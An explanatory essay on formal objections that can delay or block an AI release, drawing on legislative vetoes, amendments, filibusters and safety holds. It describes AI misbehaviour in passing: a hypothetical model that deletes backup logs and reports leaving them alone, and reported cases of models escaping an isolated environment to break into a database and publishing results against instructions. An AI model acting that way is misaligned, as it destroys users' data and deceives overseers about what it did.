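# Formal objections that can halt an AI release: lessons from legislatures, organisations and safety-critical work

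## What is a formal objection, and how does it differ from a vote or a warning?

A formal objection is a recorded statement against a proposed action which, under a rule, delays the action, blocks it or requires an answer. Legislatures, standards bodies, hazardous industries and research review boards all have such rules. In ancient Rome, the tribunes of the plebs could stop public business even though they had no power to run it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes this arrangement among fifty precedents for control over AI. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, face the same design question whenever they prepare a release, which means making a model available outside the company. They have to decide whether someone who thinks the release is dangerous should be able to delay it, and on what terms.

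Suppose a company plans to release a model at nine tomorrow morning. This afternoon an engineer on the testing team gave the model a copy of a customer's file system and told it to tidy up. In three of forty trials, the model deleted the backup logs and reported that it had left them alone. The engineer can say exactly what happened and why it matters, since a customer might not discover the loss until it needed the logs. But the engineer does not know the cause and has no fix.

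If the engineer is only allowed to warn, they send a message to whoever runs the release. The rules allow that person to agree and cancel the release, or to skim the message and release the model on time.

A right to a written answer changes less than it appears to, but it does require somebody to explain, under their own name, why three failures in forty are tolerable or why the test was unrepresentative. The deadline matters because an answer due before nine o'clock might alter the decision, whereas one due within a fortnight will arrive when customers already have the model.

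A delaying objection holds an action for a fixed time or until a review ends, after which the action may proceed. During a 72-hour hold, the testing team could run the trial four hundred times instead of forty and look for a cause. The engineer does not have to persuade anyone tonight, and the company loses three days if the fault is in the test.

The last possibility is a veto, a power to block an action that others favour. Because the engineer has no fix, nobody can say in advance what would end the block. The release waits until the engineer relents, somebody else finds a fix, or an authorised person or body overrides the objection, meaning they decide to go ahead despite it. A veto that nobody can override is called absolute.

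Only the bare warning falls outside the definition of a formal objection. If people remain unsure after a warning, the release stays on schedule, whereas a hold blocks the release while they are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that works like a hold, although it covers training and testing, and a monitoring system raises the alarm. When that system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

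### Votes, advice, disclosure, refusal and resignation

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a procedure for handling a "Formal Objection" that shows how one differs from a vote or a warning. An objection is always against a particular decision. Staff first look for a solution that nobody opposes. If they fail, a council either sustains the objection, which overturns the decision, or overrules it, which lets the decision stand. The council can overrule an objection that has some merit if it is too weak to overturn the decision.

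A losing vote is also a recorded "no", but it has no further effect once the majority has won. Its force depends on how many others vote the same way, and voters seldom have to give a reason. One person may be enough for a formal objection, because a rule gives it its force. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. A procedure can also use both, as when the W3C council cannot agree about an objection and its chair calls a vote.

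Advice does not change who makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards and leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. Such advice may carry great weight in practice, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count it as control, a word they reserve for people who can prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome. This is a stricter standard than the one for a formal objection. A right to a written answer is enough for a formal objection but not for control. That right belongs to a dissent procedure, a process that records and answers a disagreement, usually without stopping the action.

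Whistleblowing is disclosure to outsiders, such as a regulator or a journalist. Its effect depends on how they respond, which may take months. The law may protect whistleblowers without giving them any power to stop the release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found whistleblower protections for covered employees in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, but none in New York's RAISE Act of the same year.

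Conscientious refusal means declining to take part. The engineer could refuse to work on tomorrow's launch, but the company could give the job to a colleague, so refusal stops the launch only when nobody else can do the work. Resignation goes further and usually ends the objector's say in later decisions. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on stress-testing alignment, stayed and publicly put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Both were speaking about AI development in general, and neither a resignation nor a public estimate by itself puts a hold on a particular model.

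### Six features for comparing mechanisms

Rules for objecting differ so much that the word "veto" alone says little about any of them. Six features make them comparable.

The first is standing, the right to lodge an objection that counts under the rules. A company might give it to the head of safety, everyone who tested the model, all staff, or an outside evaluator. Narrow standing can exclude the one person who saw the failure, but wide standing lets people who know little about the model lodge objections that someone then has to review.

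A reasoned objection counts only if it states its grounds, and rules vary in how much they require. W3C tells objectors that a vague claim such as "this is bad for privacy" is not enough, because the council evaluates the arguments it receives and does not look for others. It also tells the council not to dismiss an objection merely for lacking incontrovertible proof. Under a similar rule, an objection citing three bad trials in forty would probably count, but one based on general unease about the model would not.

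A rule may also require objectors to say what should be done instead, as well as why an action should not go ahead. On an undated page for a working group, W3C asks objectors to propose changes that would remove the objection, but only "whenever possible". If the council sustains an objection, it can suggest a repair but cannot dictate one, and the group whose decision it struck down has to design a new way forward. At W3C, finding a fault is a separate task from fixing it, as it would be for the engineer.

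The fourth feature is what the objection does and for how long, and the fifth is who can override it. An objection's strength depends on both. If a manager can override the engineer's veto with a two-line email, the release may still go out at nine. A 72-hour hold sounds weaker than a veto, but it would do more to delay the release if nobody could shorten it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want both features written down for the outside supervisor they propose: a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and publication of every override with the name of the person who ordered it and the reason.

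Finally, objectors need protection, because people won't use a formal right to object if doing so ends careers. Protection can mean a ban on retaliation, as in stop-work authority schemes, which let workers halt a task they believe is unsafe until someone has checked it. It can also mean limiting who sees the objector's name. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose showing challengers' names to the supervisor but leaving them out of the public summary. W3C staff routinely anonymise objections on easily resolved matters to spare the members who file them unproductive attention.

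### From training to release

A frontier model reaches the public through a series of steps that overlap in practice, starting with training. The developer runs the model over huge amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, then refines it with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good performance on set tasks. Work can stop even at this stage. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

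Next, the developer and some outsiders test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking ability, the automation of AI research, and alignment, which is roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend. The outside evaluator METR contributed tests. Many of the conclusions are judgements. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace rare experts. It also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. An employee could accept all the measurements and still judge the risks to be greater than Anthropic did.

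In the safety review, people decide whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Sign-off follows the review, when an authorised person or body approves the release. The engineer in the example has found the problem after most of this work is over, when the launch date is fixed and colleagues are waiting.

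Sign-off doesn't have to give everyone access to the model at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Staged access lets an objector oppose one stage of a release rather than all of it. The engineer might object only to general availability and accept a trial with twenty customers who keep separate backups.

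### Internal deployment

A company may use a model internally before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 deployed internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model only internally and never release it.

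The internal version of a model can also differ from the public one. Kwon and Casper point to "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use in research, and to internal systems that can change code or launch training runs. Outsiders see little of this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight.

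Harm can therefore come before any release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, models under test, including an unreleased one, escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Those models were technically still at the research stage. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI took that model down, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use.

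A right to object that begins only at release would have covered neither case. Extending the right to internal use is hard because such use has no obvious start date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act direct developers to review their safeguards before deploying a frontier model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

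OpenAI could withdraw its misbehaving model because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer has the same control over a hosted release, in which customers send requests to the developer's machines. The developer can filter those requests, add safeguards, or switch the model off. Switching it off prevents further use but doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the file of weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run the model without contacting the developer again. Users can also share copies or retrain them to remove the model's refusals. If the developer later deletes the file from its website, nobody can download it there, but copies elsewhere are unaffected. The developer has no complete list of who holds them and no way to switch them off. For Rosenbacke and colleagues,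 this is where the comparison with a car recall fails, since a carmaker can trace the vehicles it has sold and take them back.

An objection to publishing a model's weights must come before publication to keep them out of circulation, while a late objection to a hosted model can still limit the damage. This difference now applies to more capable models too, because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the 2026 edition of the same report, adds that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace with open weights.

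### The cost of stopping

Companies that freely hand out the power to block a step, even an irreversible one, risk false alarms, which are objections that stop an action that would have been safe. In the example, a fault in the copied file system might have caused the three bad trials, and a hold would then keep a useful product from customers for nothing. Objectors can also act for bad reasons. Someone may resent the team whose model is about to ship, or may have lost an argument about company strategy and want to use a safety rule to reopen it.

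Stopping work has serious drawbacks even when there is a good reason to stop. OpenAI wrote that tightening its research environments after the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pauses alone may also fall behind rivals that continue, without making anyone safer.

No rule removes the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that, under their own proposal, a low threshold for stopping disrupts safe work and a high one lets dangerous work continue. Everyone at the company can see how many days a hold delayed a release, but nobody can see a disaster it prevented, so a power to object that works well may look from the inside like a series of needless delays.

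## How do legislatures let members object with stated reasons?

Some constitutions and parliamentary rules provide for objections with stated reasons. Four examples are the reasoned amendment in the British Parliament, the US president's veto, the reasoned opinions that national parliaments send to the European Commission, and the French motion to reject a bill before debate. None requires the objector to propose something better. They differ in how much explanation they require, and far more in what happens after an objection.

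### The reasoned amendment in Westminster

MPs first debate and vote on most House of Commons bills at second reading, when they consider the principle of the bill and decide whether it should go further. They cannot change its clauses at this stage. According to the Institute for Government, the only amendment they can propose is one that would reject the whole bill and give reasons.

A reasoned amendment changes the wording of the motion before the House, not the text of the bill. A minister moves "That the Bill be now read a second time". An opponent then moves to replace everything after "That" with a statement that this House declines to give the bill a second reading because of certain faults. These faults can be varied. One of UK Parliament's *Examples of reasoned amendments*, directed at a finance bill that followed the 2017 Budget, includes objections about both austerity and the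 duty on Scotch whisky.

Any MP may table a reasoned amendment, and the rules on what reasons it can give are loose. In 1995 the Canadian government's chief whip argued that a reasoned amendment to a firearms bill was out of order because it did not oppose the bill's principle. The Deputy Speaker disagreed, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Second reading stage*. He quoted an earlier ruling based on Erskine May, the standard guide to British procedure, and said that a member could oppose a bill's principle but could also object to its policy or provisions, or to the circumstances in which the government had introduced it. He allowed the amendment, and the House voted it down about three weeks later.

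Offering an alternative can count against the objector. The House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Lucien Lamoureux 1966* explains that Canada adopted its conditions for these amendments from British practice. Canadian Speakers gave increasing weight to whether an amendment opposed the principle of the bill. In one case reported by the House of Commons of Canada, a member named Knowles moved that a bill should not go forward and that the government should consider presenting a different one, with effective control over election expenses. The Acting Speaker ruled the amendment out of order. He said that it did not oppose the principle of the bill, and that it anticipated changes members could propose after second reading, the stage for deciding whether a bill should proceed.

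When several MPs table rival reasoned amendments, the Speaker selects the one on which the House will vote and by convention does not explain the choice. If the amendment passes, it stops the bill just as a defeat at second reading would, as UK Parliament's *Reasoned amendment on second reading motion approved* confirms. Erskine May's *Second reading moved* gives two reasons why a bill defeated at this stage cannot proceed: the House sets no future day for the second reading, and nobody may introduce a bill in substantially the same terms during the same session. If the amendment fails, the Speaker must put the original motion to the vote at once, under a standing order that UK Parliament traces back to at least 1967. Opponents can then still vote the bill down, but without formally stating their reasons.

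Governments with a majority very rarely lose either vote. *Parliamentary Stages of a Government Bill* (2015) dates the last defeat of a government bill at second reading to 1986, when the Commons rejected a Shops Bill that would have relaxed Sunday trading law. Most reasoned amendments can therefore have a practical effect only before the vote.

### The 2025 welfare bill

In March 2025 the Labour government announced cuts to disability and sickness benefits, including tighter eligibility for the personal independence payment (PIP), the main disability benefit in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chaired the Treasury committee, led a reasoned amendment against the resulting Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill. When Parliament published the amendment, 108 Labour MPs had signed it (Benefits and Work, *108 Labour rebels sign amendment to kill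 PIP cuts bill*). By 27 June, 126 had signed (Alliance News, *UK government announces concessions to welfare bill after talks*, 2025). The government had a working majority of 165, so 83 of its own MPs could defeat it by voting with a united opposition.

Ministers made concessions before the debate began. They promised that people already receiving PIP would keep it under the existing rules, protected the incomes of those already receiving the health payment in universal credit, and brought forward some spending on employment support (Folley, 2025, *50 Labour MPs vote against welfare bill*). PoliticsHome reported that Hillier withdrew her amendment and urged colleagues to "bank" the concessions.

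Another Labour MP, Rachael Maskell, then tabled a replacement, which 39 MPs signed (Kountcheva, 2025, *PIP U-turn in welfare bill*). The Speaker selected it for a vote on 1 July. Its text accepted the need for reform and agreed with the government's principles (TheyWorkForYou, 2025, *Universal Credit and Personal Independent Payment Bill*). Maskell objected that the government had not formally consulted disabled people or published an assessment of the effects on health or care needs. She also objected that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, would not publish its analysis of the employment effects until the autumn, and that the government was still waiting for two reviews, including one of the PIP assessment by its disability minister, Stephen Timms.

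Maskell's amendment objected without saying what the benefit rules should be. Like the engineer with the three bad trials, she argued that the people in charge did not yet know enough to proceed.

Less than two hours before the final vote, Timms told MPs that the government would remove the new PIP rules from the bill and change eligibility only after his review. MPs then rejected Maskell's amendment by 328 votes to 149, with 42 Labour MPs supporting it, according to *How every MP voted on Labour’s welfare bill* (2025). None of the 120 Conservatives voted on the amendment, which would have failed even with their support. Morning Star's *Disability cuts pass in Parliament after repeated government concessions* reports that they did vote against the bill itself. The bill passed its second reading by 335 votes to 260, with 49 Labour MPs voting against it, according to the BBC's *Government wins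 vote on watered-down welfare bill after concessions*.

Hillier withdrew her amendment and Maskell's was defeated, but the bill still lost its most significant measures. The Treasury had expected the reforms to save £4.8 billion. After the concessions, the head of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, said they would produce no net savings in 2029/30, according to The Independent. Bargaining this late also made for poor lawmaking. Mary Kelly Foy, a Labour MP, told the House that she had gone out for a banana and returned to find that things had changed again, which left her less sure what she was voting on.

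Eight days later the bill returned for its final Commons stages, and this time Maskell offered an alternative. She proposed that people with fluctuating conditions should receive the existing rate of universal credit instead of the lower rate for new claimants. MPs defeated her proposal by 334 votes to 149, according to the BBC's *Government's watered-down benefits bill clears Commons*. The House then passed the bill by 336 to 242, according to TheyWorkForYou. Maskell's proposal received as many votes as her earlier objection, although the two votes were on different questions.

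### The presidential veto

In the United States, the right to object belongs to the president, who is not a member of the legislature. Under Article I of the Constitution, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill passed by both chambers of Congress or send it back. A president who sends it back must return it "with his Objections" to the chamber where it began. That chamber must copy the objections into its official journal and reconsider the bill. If two-thirds of the members voting there still favour it, the bill and the objections go to the other chamber. A two-thirds vote there overrides the veto and makes the bill law. Both chambers must record how each member voted.

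The US Constitution does not limit the grounds for a veto or require the president to draft a better bill. George Washington issued the first veto in 1792, against a bill that divided the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. His message contained two short objections: no single ratio of people to seats would produce the bill's allocation, and eight states would get more than the constitutional maximum of one representative for every 30,000 people. Washington did not propose an allocation, but his objections were specific enough for Congress to write one. The House failed to override the veto, and within days Congress passed a new bill with a uniform ratio of one to 33,000.

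Early presidents mostly justified their vetoes on constitutional grounds. Andrew Jackson widened those grounds in 1832, when he vetoed a new charter for the Bank of the United States partly because he thought the bank gave unfair advantages to the rich. Since then, a president's disagreement with a policy has been sufficient reason for a veto.

From George Washington's presidency to the end of Joe Biden's in January 2025, US presidents returned roughly 1,530 bills to Congress with objections. Congress overrode 112 of those vetoes, or about one in fourteen. On 1 January 2021, for example, it enacted the annual defence bill over Donald Trump's veto. One of his objections was that the bill did not repeal a law shielding internet companies from liability for what their users post. The House voted to override by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, without changing the bill. Congress must reconsider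 a vetoed bill, but with enough votes it can override the veto without rebutting the president's reasons.

### Reasoned opinions in the European Union

National parliaments in the European Union have a weaker right to object, with a stricter test of relevance. The European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, sends them each draft. Its standard covering letter, *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2)* (2025), gives them eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion on why the draft breaches the principle of subsidiarity. Under that principle, the EU should act only where member states cannot adequately achieve the aim themselves and the EU could do it better. A parliament that simply thinks the proposal is bad policy can write to the Commission, but its letter does not count as a reasoned opinion.

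Each national parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. With 27 member states there are 54 votes, and reasoned opinions worth a third of them, or 18, trigger a "yellow card". For proposals on police and criminal justice cooperation, a quarter is enough. The Commission must then review the draft and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it, just as the objectors must give reasons for their objections.

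Under the ordinary legislative procedure, national parliaments trigger an "orange card" when their opinions opposing a draft represent more than half of their votes. If the Commission keeps the draft, either 55 per cent of the member governments or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament can stop it on subsidiarity grounds. National parliaments have never triggered an orange card.

National parliaments in the EU have reached the lower threshold three times. The first time, in 2012, they objected to a draft regulation on the right to strike. *More than one in three national Parliaments rejects the European Commission's proposal* reported that opponents had 19 votes and needed 18. The Commission withdrew the draft but did not accept that it had breached subsidiarity. It said the proposal was unlikely to win enough political support from governments and the European Parliament.

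In 2013 parliaments cast 18 votes objecting to a plan for a European Public Prosecutor's Office to pursue fraud against the EU budget, exceeding the threshold of 14. The Commission kept the plan, denying any breach of subsidiarity and treating complaints about the policy itself as outside the procedure. Member states could not agree unanimously, so in 2017 twenty of them set up the office without the rest.

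The third card came in 2016, when parliaments cast 22 votes against proposed rules on pay for workers whom employers send temporarily to another member state. The threshold was 19, because the United Kingdom was still a member. Most of the objections came from central and eastern Europe. The Commission answered that sending workers across borders was by definition a cross-border matter, and kept the proposal. The EU adopted a revised version in 2018.

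The Commission did not concede in any of these cases that its draft breached the principle of subsidiarity, which is the one point a reasoned opinion has to argue. The 2012 yellow card may still have helped to get the draft withdrawn by showing how much opposition it faced, but a petition with the same signatures might have done that too.

The number of reasoned opinions has fallen since. The European Commission's *Annual report 2022 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2023) counted 32, with no more than five, worth at most ten votes, on any one proposal. The European Parliament received 22 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, according to the Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). The Commission says such opinions are usually rarer in years when one Commission hands over to the next, such as 2024. It also reports that some parliaments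 now prefer to engage earlier, before positions are settled. A conference of the parliaments' European affairs committees has asked for a lower threshold. The Commission opposes this and says it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

### The French motion to reject a bill

A member of the French National Assembly can propose a *motion de rejet préalable* (motion for prior rejection) to end debate on a bill before the chamber examines any of its articles. The Assembly's rules let the mover argue in a speech either that the bill violates the Constitution or that there is no reason to deliberate on it. The second ground is broad enough to cover almost any objection. If a majority supports the motion, the Assembly has rejected the bill.

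A bill can survive this because France has two chambers. When they disagree, a joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators can draft a compromise, which then returns to both. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted a Green motion against the government's immigration bill by 270 votes to 265. The joint committee wrote a harsher text, closer to the version that the conservative Senate had passed. Both chambers approved it eight days after the Green motion was adopted, so the Greens ended up with a law they liked even less than the bill they had opposed.

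In May 2025, supporters of a bill deliberately used the motion to get this effect. The Duplomb bill, named after the conservative senator Laurent Duplomb, loosened several farming rules. It would have allowed farmers to resume using acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid insecticide that France had banned. The Senate had already passed it. In the Assembly, opponents on the left tabled most of some 3,500 amendments, enough to use up the debating time. Julien Dive, who was steering the bill through the Assembly and wanted it to pass, moved to reject it, arguing that the obstruction left no other way forward.

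The Assembly adopted the motion on 26 May by 274 votes to 121, with the bill's supporters voting to reject it and its opponents voting against rejection. All the amendments were dropped, and the bill went to the joint committee on the basis of the Senate's text. The committee met in private and agreed on a version that the Assembly passed on 8 July by 316 votes to 223. In August the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the provision on neonicotinoids for environmental reasons but found nothing unconstitutional in the use of the motion.

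Dive's tactic worked because rejecting the bill sent it to a smaller group in which his side was stronger. A company could create the same loophole if a formal objection moved the decision on a release from a broad safety review to a handful of executives. The people most eager to release the model would then have a motive to file an objection.

### What the duty to give reasons changes

The clearest effect of stating reasons is that the record shows why members objected. After an ordinary defeat, a reader has to work out from the speeches why the bill failed, and the members who voted against it may have had incompatible motives. If a reasoned amendment passes, the majority has also voted for the stated reasons. A veto message keeps reasons on record too, even if Congress overrides the veto, because the objections stay in the journal beside the names of those who voted.

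Writing down reasons takes little effort, however, and politicians do so at length. In 2023 the leaders of the British government in the House of Lords complained about "regret" amendments, which record criticism of a bill without stopping it. The last four at second reading had averaged more than 110 words each. The House of Lords Procedure and Privileges Committee's *Amendments to motions; Terms of reference of the International Agreements Committee* (2023) recommended that members keep such texts concise, relevant and free of intemperate language. The committee offered this only as guidance, since no official in the Lords can refuse a badly worded motion.

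The welfare bill suggests that written reasons can show the other side what to offer, but not necessarily what will be enough. Ministers began negotiating because of the number of signatures on Hillier's amendment. Timms's late concession then directly met one of Maskell's written objections, that ministers were acting before his review was complete. Both amendments also objected to the lack of formal consultation and the missing employment forecast. Although ministers had supplied neither by 1 July, only 42 Labour MPs voted for Maskell's amendment, compared with the 126 who had signed Hillier's. Most of the rebels evidently cared more about who would lose money than about these gaps in the evidence.

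Reasons seem to matter least to the outcome. If Congress's adjournment prevents the president from returning a bill, the president can kill it by leaving it unsigned for ten days. Presidents have used this "pocket veto" more than a thousand times, and the Constitution does not require them to state any objections. The pocket veto is stronger than an ordinary veto because Congress cannot override it and can only pass a new bill. A president who explained every pocket veto would lose no power by doing so.

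A duty to give reasons can also reduce support for an objection. In Hansard's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025), Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, told MPs she opposed the welfare bill because health and disability benefits were heading for £100 billion a year and the bill did nothing to fix that. Maskell thought the bill too harsh. Both wanted to stop it, but Conservatives could hardly vote for an objection based on the poverty the cuts would cause. The later vote against the bill, which required no stated reasons, drew 111 more objectors than the reasoned objection had. A company that required several objectors before it held a release would have to decide whether to count everyone who wanted to stop or only those who agreed on why.

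## How do legislatures limit delay and obstruction?

### The liberum veto

From the middle of the seventeenth century to the late eighteenth, a single deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. The deputy only had to call out "Nie pozwalam" ("I do not allow"), without giving a reason, and no majority could override this *liberum veto*, or free veto. Because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, an objection to any one of them cancelled them all.

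The liberum veto grew out of a milder custom. Early Sejms weighed opinions instead of counting votes, and an objection prompted members to look for a compromise, according to Choińska-Mika in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*. Members could, for example, leave a dispute for the next Sejm or pass a law that bound only the districts whose deputies accepted it, according to Lewandowska-Malec (2025) in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*. They took little notice of threats to walk out.

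That changed on 9 March 1652, when a deputy named Władysław Siciński protested against prolonging the session and left. The marshal, who presided over the deputies, treated the objection as valid even though Siciński never came back. Lewandowska-Malec thinks this was the real mistake, because members could bargain with an objector only if he stayed in the room. From 1666 the marshal had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, until the deputy relented. Suspensions counted towards the session's limit of about six weeks, so a deputy could block business by holding out until the session expired.

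Members tried to limit the veto by distinguishing objections based on law from those based on private interest. They also tried to accept objections only when the king, senators and deputies were sitting together. Neither attempt worked, which Lewandowska-Malec attributes to the close link between the veto and freedom of speech.

About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763. Of these, 53 passed no laws, and the veto broke up 32 of the 53. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had elected a marshal. The worst period was the last, between 1697 and 1762, when only 12 of 37 Sejms passed any laws.

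The deputy who cast the veto was often acting for somebody else. Powerful factions were usually behind the broken sessions, according to the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna. Foreign governments also bribed deputies. In the eighteenth century Russia, with Prussia's help, protected the veto to prevent reform, as Zielińska explains in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*.

Nobles could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn association for an emergency, because a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. In 1764 reformers used a confederation, with Russian troops in the country, to start introducing majority votes on most economic and tax matters. Conservatives with foreign backing protected the veto in a set of "cardinal laws" in 1768. A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. By then Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken part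 of the country, and by 1795 they had taken the rest.

Historians disagree about how much the veto was to blame for this. Władysław Konopczyński's 1918 study condemned it as a constitutional anomaly, and Polish schools taught that view for a century. Michał Dankowski blames the nobles' short-sightedness more than the rule. Lewandowska-Malec, reviewing his book, replies that the nobles had good reason to fear an absolute monarchy, and points to other causes of decline, including the kings' dynastic wars, plague and the growing power of the great landowners. The record of the sessions gives some support to those who look beyond the veto, since nine of the 25 Sejms that enacted nothing between 1697 and 1762 failed through filibustering or procedural trouble without anyone formally using it. But the veto did make it cheap to paralyse the Sejm, because a foreign ambassador had to bribe only one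 deputy.

### Closure and timetables in the House of Commons

Until the 1880s British MPs could talk for as long as they liked, though they never had a veto of this kind. In January 1881 Irish members led by Charles Stewart Parnell set out to stop a bill that would let the authorities in Ireland detain suspects without trial. One sitting began on a Monday afternoon and lasted more than 41 hours. On the Wednesday morning the Speaker, Henry Brand, refused to hear anyone else and put the question to a vote, although no rule allowed him to do this.

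The House adopted a rule known as closure the next year and strengthened it in 1887. Any MP can move "That the question be now put". The Speaker can refuse the motion as an abuse of the rules or an infringement of the minority's rights. Otherwise MPs vote on it immediately, and it needs a majority that includes at least 100 members. Closure stopped MPs from defeating government bills with marathon speeches. It also left the minority dependent on the Speaker's judgement, since a government with a majority can nearly always find 100 votes.

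Closure ends debate on only one question at a time, so opponents of a bill could still propose many amendments and debate each one. The government responded, also in 1887, with the "guillotine", a timetable for a whole bill. When the time runs out, the House votes on whatever remains without debating it. Since the late 1990s governments have used a routine version, the programme order, which MPs normally approve straight after a bill's second reading. The 2025 welfare bill went through the Commons under such a timetable. Opponents can no longer force a government to bargain by threatening to use up its time, and parts of a long bill may leave the Commons undebated.

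The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* explains that private members' bills, which come from MPs outside the government, have no programme order. The Commons debates them on a small number of Fridays, when many MPs are in their constituencies. An opponent can still "talk out" such a bill by speaking until the sitting ends, unless its supporters can get 100 members to vote for closure.

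### Sixty votes in the US Senate

The US Senate limits obstruction by letting senators vote to end debate, but since 1806 no general rule has let a bare majority do so on an ordinary bill. A filibuster is an attempt to prevent a vote by prolonging debate. John Thune, the Republican leader, says the founders designed the Senate this way to give a minority a voice. The political scientist Sarah Binder told senators that the filibuster arose by mistake. *Six Weeks Left*, an article from AMAC, a conservative advocacy group that wants the filibuster abolished, quotes both. Binder's account fits the record better, because the Senate's early rules included a motion that could have been used to end debate. Senators dropped it in 1806 as unnecessary, and long filibusters came later.

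In 1917 the US Senate adopted cloture, a procedure for ending debate that at first required the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Since 1975 cloture on most business has required three-fifths of all senators, or 60 when there are no vacancies. Sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion, which the Senate votes on during the second day of session after they file it. If 60 senators support the motion, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours considering the matter before voting on it, and that vote needs only a simple majority. A bill may have to go through this twice, first to come up for debate and again to reach a final vote, so even a minority too small to defeat cloture can delay it for days.

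Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, a bill's supporters have to produce 60 senators, while opponents need not speak or even turn up. Critics think this puts the burden on the wrong side. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House, calls it a "zombie filibuster", according to Newsmax's *Sen. Thune* (2026). Senator Mike Lee has proposed making opponents hold the floor continuously. Thomas (2026), in *Sen. Thune Rules Out Filibuster Change for SAVE Act*, reports that Thune worries this could tie up the Senate for a long time and crowd out other work. The present rule spares the majority that disruption, but it also lets opponents object with almost no effort.

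A minority can use the threshold to demand changes as well as to stop a bill. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) describes how Democrats refused to advance money for immigration enforcement after federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota. The Democrats wanted agents to have better training, wear body cameras and be banned from wearing face masks. The Department of Homeland Security shut down on 14 February, and airport security staff went weeks without pay. In late March the Senate unanimously agreed to fund the department except for the disputed agencies, but the House passed a different bill, and the shutdown continued into April. Republicans then turned to budget reconciliation, which allows certain tax and spending measures to pass with a simple majority.

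Majorities have also exempted some decisions from the 60-vote rule. In 2013 Democrats let a simple majority end debate on nominations to executive posts and to every federal court except the Supreme Court. Republicans added the Supreme Court in 2017. In September 2025 they allowed the Senate to confirm many executive nominees below cabinet level together, and a week later it confirmed 48 at once. Ending debate on a formal rule change takes two-thirds of those voting, so each time the majority instead voted to overturn the presiding officer's reading of the existing rules, which takes only a simple majority. These changes cleared backlogs of nominees, but the minority can no longer block a judge it considers unfit, and a president whose party controls the Senate has less reason to choose nominees the other side can accept.

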